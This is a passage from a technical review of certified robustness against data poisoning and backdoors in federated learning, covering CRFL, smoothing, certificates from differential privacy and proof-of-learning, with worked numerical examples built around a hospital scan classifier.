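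The server then adds noise, which makes the resulting model random. Xie and colleagues measure how much the distributions of possible models differ with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. A shift of 0.0006 between the centres with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives a divergence of about 0.002.

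In each clean round that follows, both runs apply the same operations, which cannot make their model distributions easier to tell apart. Clipping also keeps both models within $\rho_t$ of zero before noise is added, so the two distributions must overlap. Each clean round therefore multiplies the divergence between them by at most $2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1$, which is always below 1.

The remaining step goes from distance to labels. The vote shares of two models cannot differ by more, in divergence, than the clouds of weights they come from. The question is then how far the shares would have to move to produce a tie. If the delivered model's copies split 70% for "tumour", 10% for "clear" and 20% for other labels, the nearest split with a tie is about 36%, 36% and 27%. Its divergence from the original split is

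$$-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.1})^2\right) \approx 0.316.$$

If the attack could have caused a divergence of at most 0.316, the clean model would have given the same label. Setting the bound on the divergence equal to this limit and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the formula for the radius. As with voting certificates, the auditor needs only the delivered model, which may be poisoned.

### What clean rounds add

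The product in the formula suggests that honest training after an attack helps the model recover. The extent of the recovery depends on the ratio of the clipping threshold to the noise. The table shows the factor by which 50 clean rounds multiply the radius.

| Clipping threshold divided by noise | Radius after 50 clean rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 14,000 |
| 2 | × 3.2 |
| 3 | × 1.07 |
| 4 | × 1.002 |
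| 1,500 | × 1 |

The bottom row shows a threshold of 15 and noise of 0.01, which Cao and colleagues took as CRFL's defaults when they compared it with FLCert. In the MNIST experiment of Xie and colleagues, the ratio was about 300 at the time of the attack and rose from there. Xie and colleagues point out that in theory the radius grows without limit as training continues. The largest radius did not grow in their experiments, which they attribute to numerical issues in computing $\Phi$. But exact arithmetic would not have helped, because at a ratio of 300 each factor differs from 1 by less than one part in $10^{19{,}000}$, so no feasible number of clean rounds would change the radius.

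A ratio of 2 would require so much noise that it would obscure most of what the model had learned from the clients. The digit classifier has 7,840 weights (784 pixels times ten digits), and noise at half the clipping threshold on each weight adds up to a vector about 44 times as long as the threshold.

The procedure also does not quite match the proof. The shrinking divergence describes the spread of models over all the noise the server might have drawn during training, but the 1,000 voters are all noisy copies of the one final model the server produced. To claim the shrinkage strictly, the server would have to train many times and let the resulting models vote. This hardly matters at the default settings, because there is no shrinkage to claim, and under the proof's other assumptions honest rounds with the same noise cannot push the two models further apart.

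### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, on EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters) and on 1.8 million loan records divided among clients by US state. Every model was a *logistic regression*, a classifier with a single layer of weights.

More noise during training gave larger certified radii but lower accuracy, while the noise added to the 1,000 copies of the final model reduced accuracy only slightly. The radius shrank with more attackers, a larger share of poisoned examples or a larger scaling factor, and it grew with more clients, as the formula predicts. Results on test images with the backdoor pattern were similar to those on clean images. The distance between an attacked model and a clean one trained alongside it did fall in the rounds after the attack.

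They got much larger radii when the server replaced plain averaging with a rule that gives outlying updates less weight, and they propose using the radius to compare such rules. The proof does not strictly cover this use, because it assumes that honest clients' contributions are identical in the poisoned and clean runs. If the weights depend on the updates, an attacker's update also changes the weights of the other clients' updates.

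### What the certificate assumes

The most restrictive assumption is that the loss function is *convex*, meaning shaped like a single bowl. With a convex loss and small enough steps, training two models on the same data never moves them further apart, so an attack's effect adds up over the local steps but does not amplify itself. Logistic regression meets this condition, but deep networks do not. A tumour classifier for chest scans would almost certainly be a deep network, which CRFL's theorem does not cover.

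Even for logistic regression, $L$ needs care. Xie and colleagues derive it by assuming that every input has a length of at most 1. They scale each of the 90 features in the loan data to between 0 and 1, but a record can still be longer than 1. If they scaled the digit images the same way, an image with 100 white pixels would have a length of 10, and the correct $L$ would be several times larger and the radius several times smaller.

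The formula for $L$ also covers only changes to the input, but the attackers in the experiments changed labels as well, labelling every backdoored digit as a zero. The general theorem covers label changes by treating the label as part of the record, but swapping one label for another is then a change of length 1.41, which already exceeds the radius of 1.29 in the example above. In the case of the hospital that marks tumour scans and relabels them "clear", the relabelling causes most of the harm.

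The proof also assumes that the attackers attack in only one round, though most malicious clients would have no reason to stop after one. Xie and colleagues suggest that applying the analysis to each period in turn could handle repeated attacks. But if clean rounds do not shrink the divergence, the shifts from successive attacks can add up. In that case, a client that attacks in 100 rounds would cut the radius about a hundredfold.

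The server also cannot observe several of the quantities in the formula: how many clients are malicious, when they attack, how many examples they poison, and how much they scale their updates. If the attacker scales by 100 instead of 10, the radius falls from 1.29 to 0.13. An auditor can therefore use CRFL only to make conditional statements, such as "if one hospital attacked once and scaled its update by no more than ten, a pattern shorter than 1.29 did not change this label."

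In the imaginary clean run, the malicious client trains on clean data but still multiplies its update by the scaling factor. Xie and colleagues argue that this does no harm because it amounts to a higher learning rate. However, the certificate compares the delivered model with that run, not with one in which the client did exactly as agreed.

### A client that may do anything

CRFL, a certificate based on clipping and noise, scored zero with one malicious client in the FLCert experiments. Cao and colleagues' definition allows a malicious client to change its data by more than any certified radius, so CRFL scores zero even if no attack succeeds.

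Clipping limits even this client, but not enough. After the attack round, the poisoned and clean models both lie within $\rho$ of zero, so they are at most $2\rho$ apart. In the MNIST experiment this bound is 6, which with noise of 0.01 gives a divergence of at most 180,000. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can tolerate a divergence of at most about 0.75.

Xie and colleagues claim a certificate only against backdoors "with limited magnitude", so the zero does not contradict their theorem. They also compare CRFL favourably with ensemble federated learning, which requires training hundreds of models and certifies only whole clients. CRFL trains one model by nearly the standard procedure, and its bound can be restated in terms of the size of the pattern, the number of poisoned examples or the number of clients.

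The bounded attack describes some real threats reasonably well. Suppose an outsider tampers slightly with images on their way into a hospital's archive, while the hospital trains honestly. The scaling factor is then 1, and the number of steps and the learning rate are as agreed. Even if the outsider altered every image of one of the 20 clients, the MNIST example would give a radius of about 0.64 for an attack in one round. If the hospitals are not trusted, a proof that each client followed the agreed training procedure could establish the same three settings.

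Cao and colleagues are nevertheless right that the most important threat in federated learning is a malicious participant who sends arbitrary updates. CRFL does not prevent a hospital from doing this, and its guarantee does not cover a hospital that does. Its certificate is best understood as protection against slight tampering with data, and FLCert's as protection against dishonest participants.

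### Noise on the inputs of a finished model

Randomized smoothing originally added noise to the input, here the scan, instead of the weights, and this form also works on a federated model. It certifies that small changes to a scan will not change its label. The method makes no assumption about the classifier, so *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* could apply it to deep networks. Federated averaging produced models that were more accurate and more certifiably robust than models that clients trained only on their own data.

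The study also examined *personalization*, in which a client adapts the shared model to its own data. Personalization had advantages over both purely local and purely federated training, including more robust models and faster training. But when the researchers mixed local and shared models, the local models became less robust as they moved further from the shared one.

A certificate of this kind gives no evidence about training. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels a scan "clear" whenever it contains a certain large mark. Smoothing can certify this label for a marked scan with a large radius, because small changes to the scan leave the wrong label in place. An auditor who saw only the radius would learn nothing about the backdoor.

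The certificate does restrict very small triggers, though. If the smoothed classifier labels an unmarked scan "tumour" with a radius of 0.5, no mark smaller than 0.5 can change that label to "clear", even if a malicious hospital trained the model to respond to it. The auditor can establish this without knowing the training history or the number of malicious clients. But each scan needs its own certificate, and the attacker can choose a larger mark.

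Malicious clients may also try to fake this kind of robustness. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo and Rawat consider clients that use *adversarial training*, which means training on deliberately altered inputs to make the model resistant to them. Their attacker poisons the model so that it appears robust but has a hidden weakness to exploit later. They detect and block such updates with *abstract interpretation*, which computes what a network can output over a whole range of inputs at once. The defence is meant for rounds in which all the participating clients may be malicious, where rules such as the median fail because they need an honest majority. It preserved the model's robustness even against an attacker who adapted to the defence.

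### Relaxing the assumptions

Several newer methods do not need a convex loss, but they address poisoned examples in one central dataset. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses no noise. It computes a region guaranteed to contain every set of weights that training could reach if an attacker altered up to a given number of examples in any way, then checks what models in that region can do. This works for any model trained with standard gradient methods. The region may be much larger than the set of weights that attacks can reach, so a failure to certify does not show that an attack exists.

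*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) presents the most general smoothing method. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the size of the change to each, label changes, and the size of the change to the test input. The last limit matters for backdoors because the attacker has to put the pattern on the test scan too. CRFL instead compares the poisoned and clean models on the same scan, so it guarantees only that a scan with the pattern gets the label a clean model would give that same scan.

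The method trains each model on a small random sample of the data with noise added, and the models vote. Adding noise gives a stronger guarantee than sampling alone. If an attacker has altered 1% of the examples and each model trains on a random sample of 100, about 63% of the samples contain at least one altered example. A certificate based on sampling alone must count all of these models as lost, so it can't guarantee even a unanimous vote. But if each change has a length of at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample with a single altered example still looks much like a clean one. The vote shares can then shift by at most about 48 percentage points, so a unanimous vote would still win by at least about 52% to 48%.

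This approach did far better than an earlier one that added noise to the whole training set without sampling. In telling 1s from 7s, with changes of length up to 1 to both training and test images, the earlier method gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned. Rose and Oprea kept more than 45% certified accuracy with 2% poisoned. However, they had to train 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment.

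Limiting the size of the changes also helped much only when the limit was small. On MNIST, the certificate was much stronger when changes had a length of at most 1 than when they were unlimited, but at a limit of 2 the advantage had nearly disappeared. Turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also covers changes to training data and test inputs together. It uses tools from differential privacy to bound the effects of randomness in training and noise on the test input separately, then combines the two bounds into one certificate. Training can use noisy gradient descent or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, and neither requires a convex loss. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

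Moving these methods to federated learning takes more than changing the dataset. For methods that put noise on the training examples, the clients would have to add it, and the server could not check that they had. The server could sample random groups of clients instead of random examples, but a malicious client can change all of its examples by any amount. In Rose and Oprea's framework, allowing unlimited changes leaves only the certificate that sampling and voting give without noise. For groups of clients, that is the certificate from the random variant of FLCert.

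## Robustness certificates from differential privacy

CRFL's guarantee does not cover a client that sends arbitrary updates, partly because its server clips only the combined model. If the server instead clips each client's update, no client can move the sum by more than a fixed amount, and the server can add enough noise to hide a change of that size. Some developers already train federated models this way to protect users' privacy. Xie, Long and colleagues (2023) give Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri as examples in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, and they turn the privacy guarantee into a robustness certificate.

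### Privacy for a record and for a client

*Differential privacy* bounds how much one participant's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Here the algorithm is the whole training procedure $M$, which has to be random, and the output is a trained model. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one participant's data and any set $E$ of possible models,

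$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Let $E$ be the set of models that label a certain scan "clear", and suppose training produces such a model 10% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is zero, changing one participant's data can raise this probability to at most 16.5%, because $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65. The parameter $\varepsilon$ is called the *privacy loss*, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. A nonzero $\delta$ allows the probability to exceed the bound set by $\varepsilon$ by a small amount.

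The "participant" can be a single record, such as one scan, or a whole client, such as a hospital with all its scans. Client-level privacy implies record-level privacy with the same parameters, but record-level privacy implies only a very weak client-level guarantee. If a hospital has 1,000 scans and training has a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the factor for the whole hospital is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

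To get client-level privacy, the server picks $m$ clients at random in each round, scales down any update longer than a cap $S$, adds the updates up, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\right).$$

Every round causes some privacy loss, and the server adds up the loss over all rounds. Picking clients at random reduces the loss, because a client that is not picked does not affect that round's sum.

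For record-level privacy, each client clips the gradient of each example and adds noise during local training, so the certificate depends on every client doing this as agreed. Xie and colleagues assume that malicious clients alter their data but run the prescribed program. A client that skips the noise or sends an invented update breaks the guarantee, unless the server requires a cryptographic proof that the client added the noise. With client-level privacy, only the server has to be honest.

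### From privacy to resistance

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that differentially private training resists poisoning. If $k$ clients are malicious, we can turn the honest run into the attacked run by replacing one client at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ (for $\delta = 0$), so all $k$ together change it by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

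Ma and colleagues made this argument for altered records in a central dataset, but the same steps work for clients. The server clips every update, so the argument holds whatever the malicious clients send and however many rounds they attack. The proof does not need a convex loss, so it also covers deep networks.

To get a certificate for a label, let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the winning label over all the models that training could produce, and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. An average confidence between 0 and 1 is the sum, over all levels $a$ between 0 and 1, of the probabilities that the confidence exceeds $a$. Each of these probabilities can change by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the average can too. In the worst case, $F_A$ shrinks by this factor and $F_B$ grows by it. The label stays the same if

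$$e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A > e^{k\varepsilon}F_B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

If the classifier's average confidence in "tumour" is 0.8, the runner-up has 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, so the prediction tolerates two malicious hospitals. With two malicious hospitals, "tumour" keeps at least 0.294 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.272. With three, the bounds are 0.179 and 0.448, and the certificate fails. As with voting certificates, an attack may already have affected the scores the auditor starts from.

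Xie and colleagues derive the general version. The label holds for every $k$ below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

In the hospital example, a $\delta$ of 0.0029 lowers the limit only from 2.08 to 2.04. But $\delta$ also caps $K$. With this $\delta$ and $\varepsilon = 0.63$, even a score of 1 against 0 gives a limit of about 4.5, so no prediction can be certified against more than four malicious clients.

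An auditor also has to check what kind of change a stated $\varepsilon$ covers. Some definitions compare training with and without a client, while others replace one client's data with different data. An honest hospital that turns malicious is a replacement, which amounts to one removal and one addition, so an $\varepsilon$ of the first kind certifies only half as many malicious clients as the same $\varepsilon$ of the second kind. Xie and colleagues certify against replaced clients but take $S$ as the maximum change one client can make to the sum. That is correct for adding or removing a client, but replacing an update with its opposite can change the sum by $2S$. Their certified numbers may therefore be about twice as high as they should be, unless one reads them as comparing the attacked run with a run without the malicious clients.

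### How much privacy is best

Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly doubles the number of tolerated clients if the scores stay the same, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which brings the scores closer together. If a network has a million weights, 20 clients take part in each round, and the noise on each weight has standard deviation $S$, the noise vector after averaging is about 50 times as long as the longest update a client may send. Training can still make progress because honest updates tend to point the same way and add up over the rounds, while the noise partly cancels.

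Weak privacy gives no useful certificate. At $\varepsilon = 3$, certifying a prediction against even one malicious client requires the top class's score to be about 400 times the runner-up's.

Xie and colleagues trained models at a range of privacy levels on three tasks with two classes each:

| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | $\varepsilon$ that certified the most malicious clients |
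|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s (MNIST) | 200 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Photographs of airplanes and birds (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Positive and negative tweets (Sent140) | 805 | 10 | 0.22 |

On MNIST, the best level certified about four malicious clients, and the model classified 97% of clean images correctly. This is a modest result, because four clients are only 2% of the total and telling 0s from 1s is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. FLCert certified 81% accuracy on all ten digits with 10% of clients malicious, although with 1,000 clients instead of 200.

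The best level also depends on how many malicious clients one wants to tolerate. For two, the best $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.24 instead of 0.15. When clients held more uneven mixes of data, the models were less accurate and were certified against fewer malicious clients. Xie and colleagues also tried four ways of clipping, such as clipping each layer separately, and none was best on all three tasks.

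Record-level privacy tolerated far less poisoning than client-level privacy. On MNIST with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, record-level privacy certified robustness to about 12 altered records. Client-level privacy at the same $\varepsilon$ certified robustness to about five malicious clients, which Xie and colleagues count as roughly 1,250 records. The two experiments had different numbers of clients, but the gap is large enough that this probably matters little.

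Better privacy accounting can raise the tolerance without changing the model. Earlier calculations for a record-level method in which each client takes one training step per round left out the effect of picking clients at random. With ten of 30 clients taking part in each round, including this effect cut the calculated $\varepsilon$ after 200 rounds from 2.70 to 0.87, which roughly triples the number of altered records the certificate covers for the same scores.

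### How far an attack can succeed

Ma and colleagues also bound the success of an attack directly. They give the attacker a *cost*, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the cost could be the model's average loss on marked scans, measured against the label the attacker wants. If $J(D)$ is the expected cost with honest data and $J(D')$ the expected cost after $k$ clients have attacked, then for a cost that is never negative and $\delta = 0$,

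$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

An attacker therefore needs at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ clients to divide the cost by ten, or five clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Bounding an attack's success rate can give a much stronger guarantee than bounding its failure rate. Suppose honestly trained models give a marked scan the attacker's label 1% of the time, and two hospitals attack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Bounding the failure rate shows only that the attack fails at least 36% of the time ($0.99/e$). Bounding the success rate shows that it succeeds at most 2.7% of the time ($0.01 \times e$), or 3.5% if $\delta$ is 0.0029. Ma and colleagues prove both forms, the second by treating success as a negative cost. Xie and colleagues' experiments use the first form with the model's loss, which may partly explain why their bounds were loose for larger numbers of attackers.

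In those experiments, the bound on the attacker's cost improved whenever privacy became stronger, whereas certified predictions were strongest at an intermediate level of privacy. The bound does not measure whether the model is useful, because a model that ignored its clients would have an $\varepsilon$ of zero and be impossible to poison, but would have learned nothing.

Attackers gained almost nothing by multiplying their updates by 50 or 100, because the server clipped the updates. On CIFAR-10 with two to ten malicious clients, the averaged predictions of private models withstood attacks about as well as six robust averaging rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and sometimes better. Ma and colleagues had attacked private models trained on central data and found that attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough records, though they did less damage than the theory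 allows.

### A thousand models for one certificate

The scores $F_A$ and $F_B$ are averages over all the models that training could have produced, but the auditor usually receives one model, whose confidence in a label may be far from the average. The server therefore has to repeat training many times and average the results. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for their certified predictions. In the MNIST experiment, each client would have to take part in about a tenth of the rounds across all 1,000 runs.

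In *Certified Robustness for Free in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, the workshop paper that first stated these theorems, Xie, Long and colleagues (2021) called the robustness free because it follows from privacy that the server already provides. The theorem itself requires nothing extra, but applying it to a prediction requires repeated runs, which also use up privacy because each one accesses the clients' data again. For one CIFAR-10 certificate against four malicious clients, at only 80% confidence, simply adding the privacy losses of the separate runs gives 10.15. With that total, one client's data could change the probability of some outcomes by a factor of about 25,000.

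Scores estimated from 1,000 models are still uncertain, so for 99% confidence in each bound, Xie and colleagues subtract a margin of about 0.048 from the winner's score and add it to the runner-up's. In the hospital example, the scores change from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.752 and 0.148, and the number of tolerated hospitals falls from two to one. Certifying two would take about 43,000 models, because two was only just within the limit. With a single model, the margin is about 1.5, more than the whole range of possible scores, so the auditor cannot certify any prediction.

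The company could deliver all 1,000 models and average their outputs for each scan, as in voting. The certificate would then apply to the predictions patients receive, but each scan would require running 1,000 classifiers. If the company delivers one model, the auditor has only guarantees like the earlier backdoor bound, which gives the attack at most a 3.5% chance of working on a marked scan. That bound covers a single model, but only as a probability from before training. It also depends on the 1% success rate under honest training, which the auditor would have to estimate from other models.

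### Tighter accounting

A training procedure satisfies differential privacy for many pairs $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, so a single pair describes it only coarsely. The *privacy profile* gives the smallest $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* derives certificates from the whole profile. For private training on central data, these certificates are the strongest possible without further knowledge of the model. Rose and Oprea derive their tightest certificates from the same quantity, which they call the hockey-stick divergence.

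The gain can be large. Suppose the noise over the whole training run hides each client's influence as well as a single draw of Gaussian noise would. The work on privacy profiles found this to be a close approximation for the heavy noise in its experiments. With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, as on MNIST, and scores of 0.97 against 0.03, the formula of Xie and colleagues certifies two malicious clients, while the full profile certifies six.

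Errors in the accounting can also produce false certificates. The work on privacy profiles reports that an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues (2023) did not allow for several altered records shifting a training step further than one can. It compares its own results with a corrected version of that certificate.

The same framework covers voting. Suppose 500 groups of clients each train a model and someone draws one of the models at random. If 100 malicious clients corrupt 100 groups, the drawn model is corrupted with probability 0.2. The random draw therefore satisfies the inequality for these 100 clients with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.2$. The winner's score can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most 0.2 each, so the label is safe if the gap exceeds 0.4, the same gap that FLCert requires.

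Neither 2026 work tests federated training, but the profile calculation should carry over to client-level privacy, because capping and noising the updates of randomly chosen clients has the same mathematical form as capping and noising the gradients of randomly chosen records. The calculation would still require many trained models and a separate check for every mix of added and removed records, or 101 checks for 100 changes. The noise would also still reduce accuracy, probably more with 100 hospitals than with millions of phones, because the noise that hides one client is spread over fewer updates.

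## How proof-of-learning records and rechecks training

A proof-of-learning is meant to show that a client trained as agreed, which robustness certificates do not show. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning*, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits them with the first formal definition. They observed that training a model produces thousands of intermediate versions that only the party that trained it has seen. Those versions can therefore serve as evidence of the training.

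Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. One is settling disputes over who owns a model. Suppose a company trains a model at great expense, a thief copies the final weights, and both claim to have made it. The blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) compares owning a model to owning a car, which is yours because you spent money on it. Here the trainer is the prover, and a court or other arbitrator is the verifier. The trainer can produce the intermediate versions of the model, which the thief lacks. The proof covers only that exact model and can't link it to an imitation trained on its answers.

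The other use is outsourced training. A model's owner may spread the work over rented machines, some of which could be faulty or controlled by an attacker. Each machine is a prover, and the owner checks its results. This is closer to federated learning, although here the owner already has the data.

The name *proof-of-learning* resembles *proof-of-work*, which has Bitcoin miners solve puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Training has no such easy check, so the verifier has to repeat part of it.

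### What a proof contains

A proof has four parts, each an ordered list covering the training steps.

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoints saved at regular intervals | Gives the verifier places to start from and results to compare with |
| Data indices | Which training examples went into each batch | Lets the verifier use the same examples in the same order |
| Data signatures | A cryptographic fingerprint of each batch | Stops the prover from substituting other data later |
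| Settings | Learning rate, optimiser, loss function and architecture | Lets the verifier apply the same update rule |

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) condenses the definition into one condition. Let $w_i$ be the weights in entry $i$ of the log, $x_i$ the data used next, $g$ the training rule and $d$ a measure of distance between two sets of weights. The log is valid if, for every $i$,

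$$d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance (unrelated to the $\delta$ of differential privacy).

Jia and colleagues also set two requirements on cost. Let $C_T$ be the prover's cost of training, $C_V$ the verifier's cost of checking, and $C_A$ an attacker's cost of producing a false proof. Then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A].$$

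Checking a proof must use no more resources than training, and faking one must use at least as many as training. A *spoof* is a false proof that passes the check and takes fewer resources than honest training. An attacker who repeats the whole training gains nothing, so Jia and colleagues do not count the resulting proof as dishonest.

The threat model for proof-of-learning assumes an honest verifier and an attacker who has the final weights, architecture, settings and training data, and who can alter the data. The attacker lacks only the trainer's randomness, including the random starting weights, batch order and hardware noise.

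### Creating the log

The prover trains normally and keeps records along the way:

1. It draws the starting weights from a publicly known random distribution. If it starts from a pre-trained model, it also needs a proof-of-learning for that model.
2. At the start of each *epoch* (one pass through the training data), it divides the examples into batches at random.
3. At each step, it updates the weights on one batch and logs the batch's indices, fingerprint and settings.
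4. Every $k$ steps, it saves the weights.
5. After training, it encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs the encrypted log, and publishes the signature with a timestamp.

The encryption stops a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp stops them from claiming to have published it first. When the prover keeps its data private until the verifier asks for it, the fingerprints stop the prover from publishing a meaningless log and constructing data to fit it afterwards.

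The research code published with *Proof-of-Learning* computes a single fingerprint for the training images and leaves out their labels, so a prover that relabelled some images after training would still pass this part of the check. Including the labels in the fingerprint would fix that.

### Checking the log

The verifier decrypts the log, checks the signature and then examines the starting weights. The starting weights matter because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that training began from an extremely lucky random start.

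To rule this out, the verifier uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures how far a layer's weights deviate from the distribution they supposedly came from. The verifier rejects the proof if a deviation that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. On average, at least one layer failed the test after only seven training steps, when the model's accuracy was 10.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

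The test of the initial weights also rejects some honest provers. If the verifier tests 20 layers at the 1% level, about 18% of honest random starts fail in at least one layer. Jia and colleagues suggest correcting for multiple tests only if the layers are not drawn independently, but independent tests need the correction too. A threshold of 0.05% per layer would reduce the share of honest starts that fail to about 1%.

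If training starts from a pre-trained model, the verifier checks that model's proof and the proof of each earlier model, back to a random start. The chances of passing multiply along this chain, so if each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes 77% of the time.

The verifier then rechecks the training itself. For each epoch, it measures the distance between every pair of consecutive checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest changes. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the fingerprints and re-runs the $k$ steps. If $w'_{t+k}$ is its own result and $w_{t+k}$ the logged checkpoint, it accepts the interval when

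$$d(w'_{t+k},\, w_{t+k}) \le \delta.$$

A single failed check invalidates the proof, so honest intervals must pass almost always. With 200 checks, about 18% of honest proofs would still be rejected at a pass rate of 99.9% per check.

Jia and colleagues check the largest changes in the log because a forger who skips part of the training has to cover the gap with a jump, which will probably be among them. Honest training usually moves in small steps, since large ones tend to overshoot.

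### What storage and checking cost

If training lasts $E$ epochs of $S$ steps, the prover saves $ES/k$ checkpoints and the verifier re-runs $EQk$ steps. For example, a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of ResNet-20, needs 1.08 MB per checkpoint at four bytes per weight. Training it for 200 epochs of 391 steps takes 78,200 steps. The table shows the storage and recomputation needed if the verifier checks one interval per epoch ($Q = 1$).

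| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps re-run | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,200 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7,820 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 782 | 845 MB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 391 | 200 | 216 MB | 78,200 | 100% |

Each tenfold reduction in storage makes the check require ten times as much computation. Jia and colleagues point out that many developers already save one checkpoint per epoch, so a proof need not take extra storage. But each epoch then has only one interval, as in the last row, so checking the largest interval in every epoch means re-running the entire training.

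In practice, proof-of-learning may take more computation and storage than the 100-step row shows. The published code checks the two largest intervals per epoch by default, which raises the share to 51%. It also saves the optimiser's state with each checkpoint, which roughly doubles the storage, to about 1.7 GB. A verifier needs this state to repeat the steps because the code's CIFAR-10 training uses *momentum*, in which each update depends partly on earlier gradients. Saving the weights at half precision would halve the storage they need, and Jia and colleagues found that it introduced little error. For a network with 24 million weights, the 782 checkpoints would take about 75 GB even without the optimiser's state.

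The verifier can save time by working in parallel. Training has to run its steps in order, but each check starts from a saved checkpoint, so 200 machines could check 200 intervals at once.

The verifier also needs the training examples for every interval it re-runs. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that it sees as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

If the verifier rechecks one 100-step interval per epoch, it sees more than 99% of the training data after 16 epochs and practically all of it after 200. Even with a checkpoint at every step, it sees about 40% over 200 epochs. Sharing this much data would be a serious obstacle for hospitals, and the need to share data is the first limitation of the method that Jia and colleagues list.

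### How far an honest re-run drifts

If computers repeated calculations exactly, the verifier could demand identical weights. But graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Jia and colleagues model one training step as

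$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t) + z_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on the batch, and $z_t$ is the noise from hardware and low-level software. Each step starts from weights that already contain the earlier noise, so the differences build up.

To see how much, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The table gives the largest distance between the original and repeated weights, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. A value of 1 would mean the repeated run ended as far from the original as an independently trained model.

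| What they re-ran | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| All 200 epochs | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| All 200 epochs, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Proof-of-learning needs intermediate weights because noise accumulates during training. If a verifier repeated the whole run and compared only the final weights, this noise would make it hard to tell an honest prover from someone who had not done the training. Restarting from a logged checkpoint discards the noise accumulated up to that point.

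The special software settings required a lot of computation, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the reproduction error for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, saving one checkpoint per epoch gave a smaller reproduction error than these settings did, without slowing down training.

Others have since tried to remove the noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* presents a scheme for outsourced training and reports that it needs much less storage and time than proof-based systems. Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power, says the software library that comes with its *Verde* gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Exact repetition would also save storage, because a prover could store a short fingerprint of each checkpoint instead of the weights. Jia and colleagues could not do this, because the slightest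 difference in the weights completely changes an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint.

### Setting the tolerance

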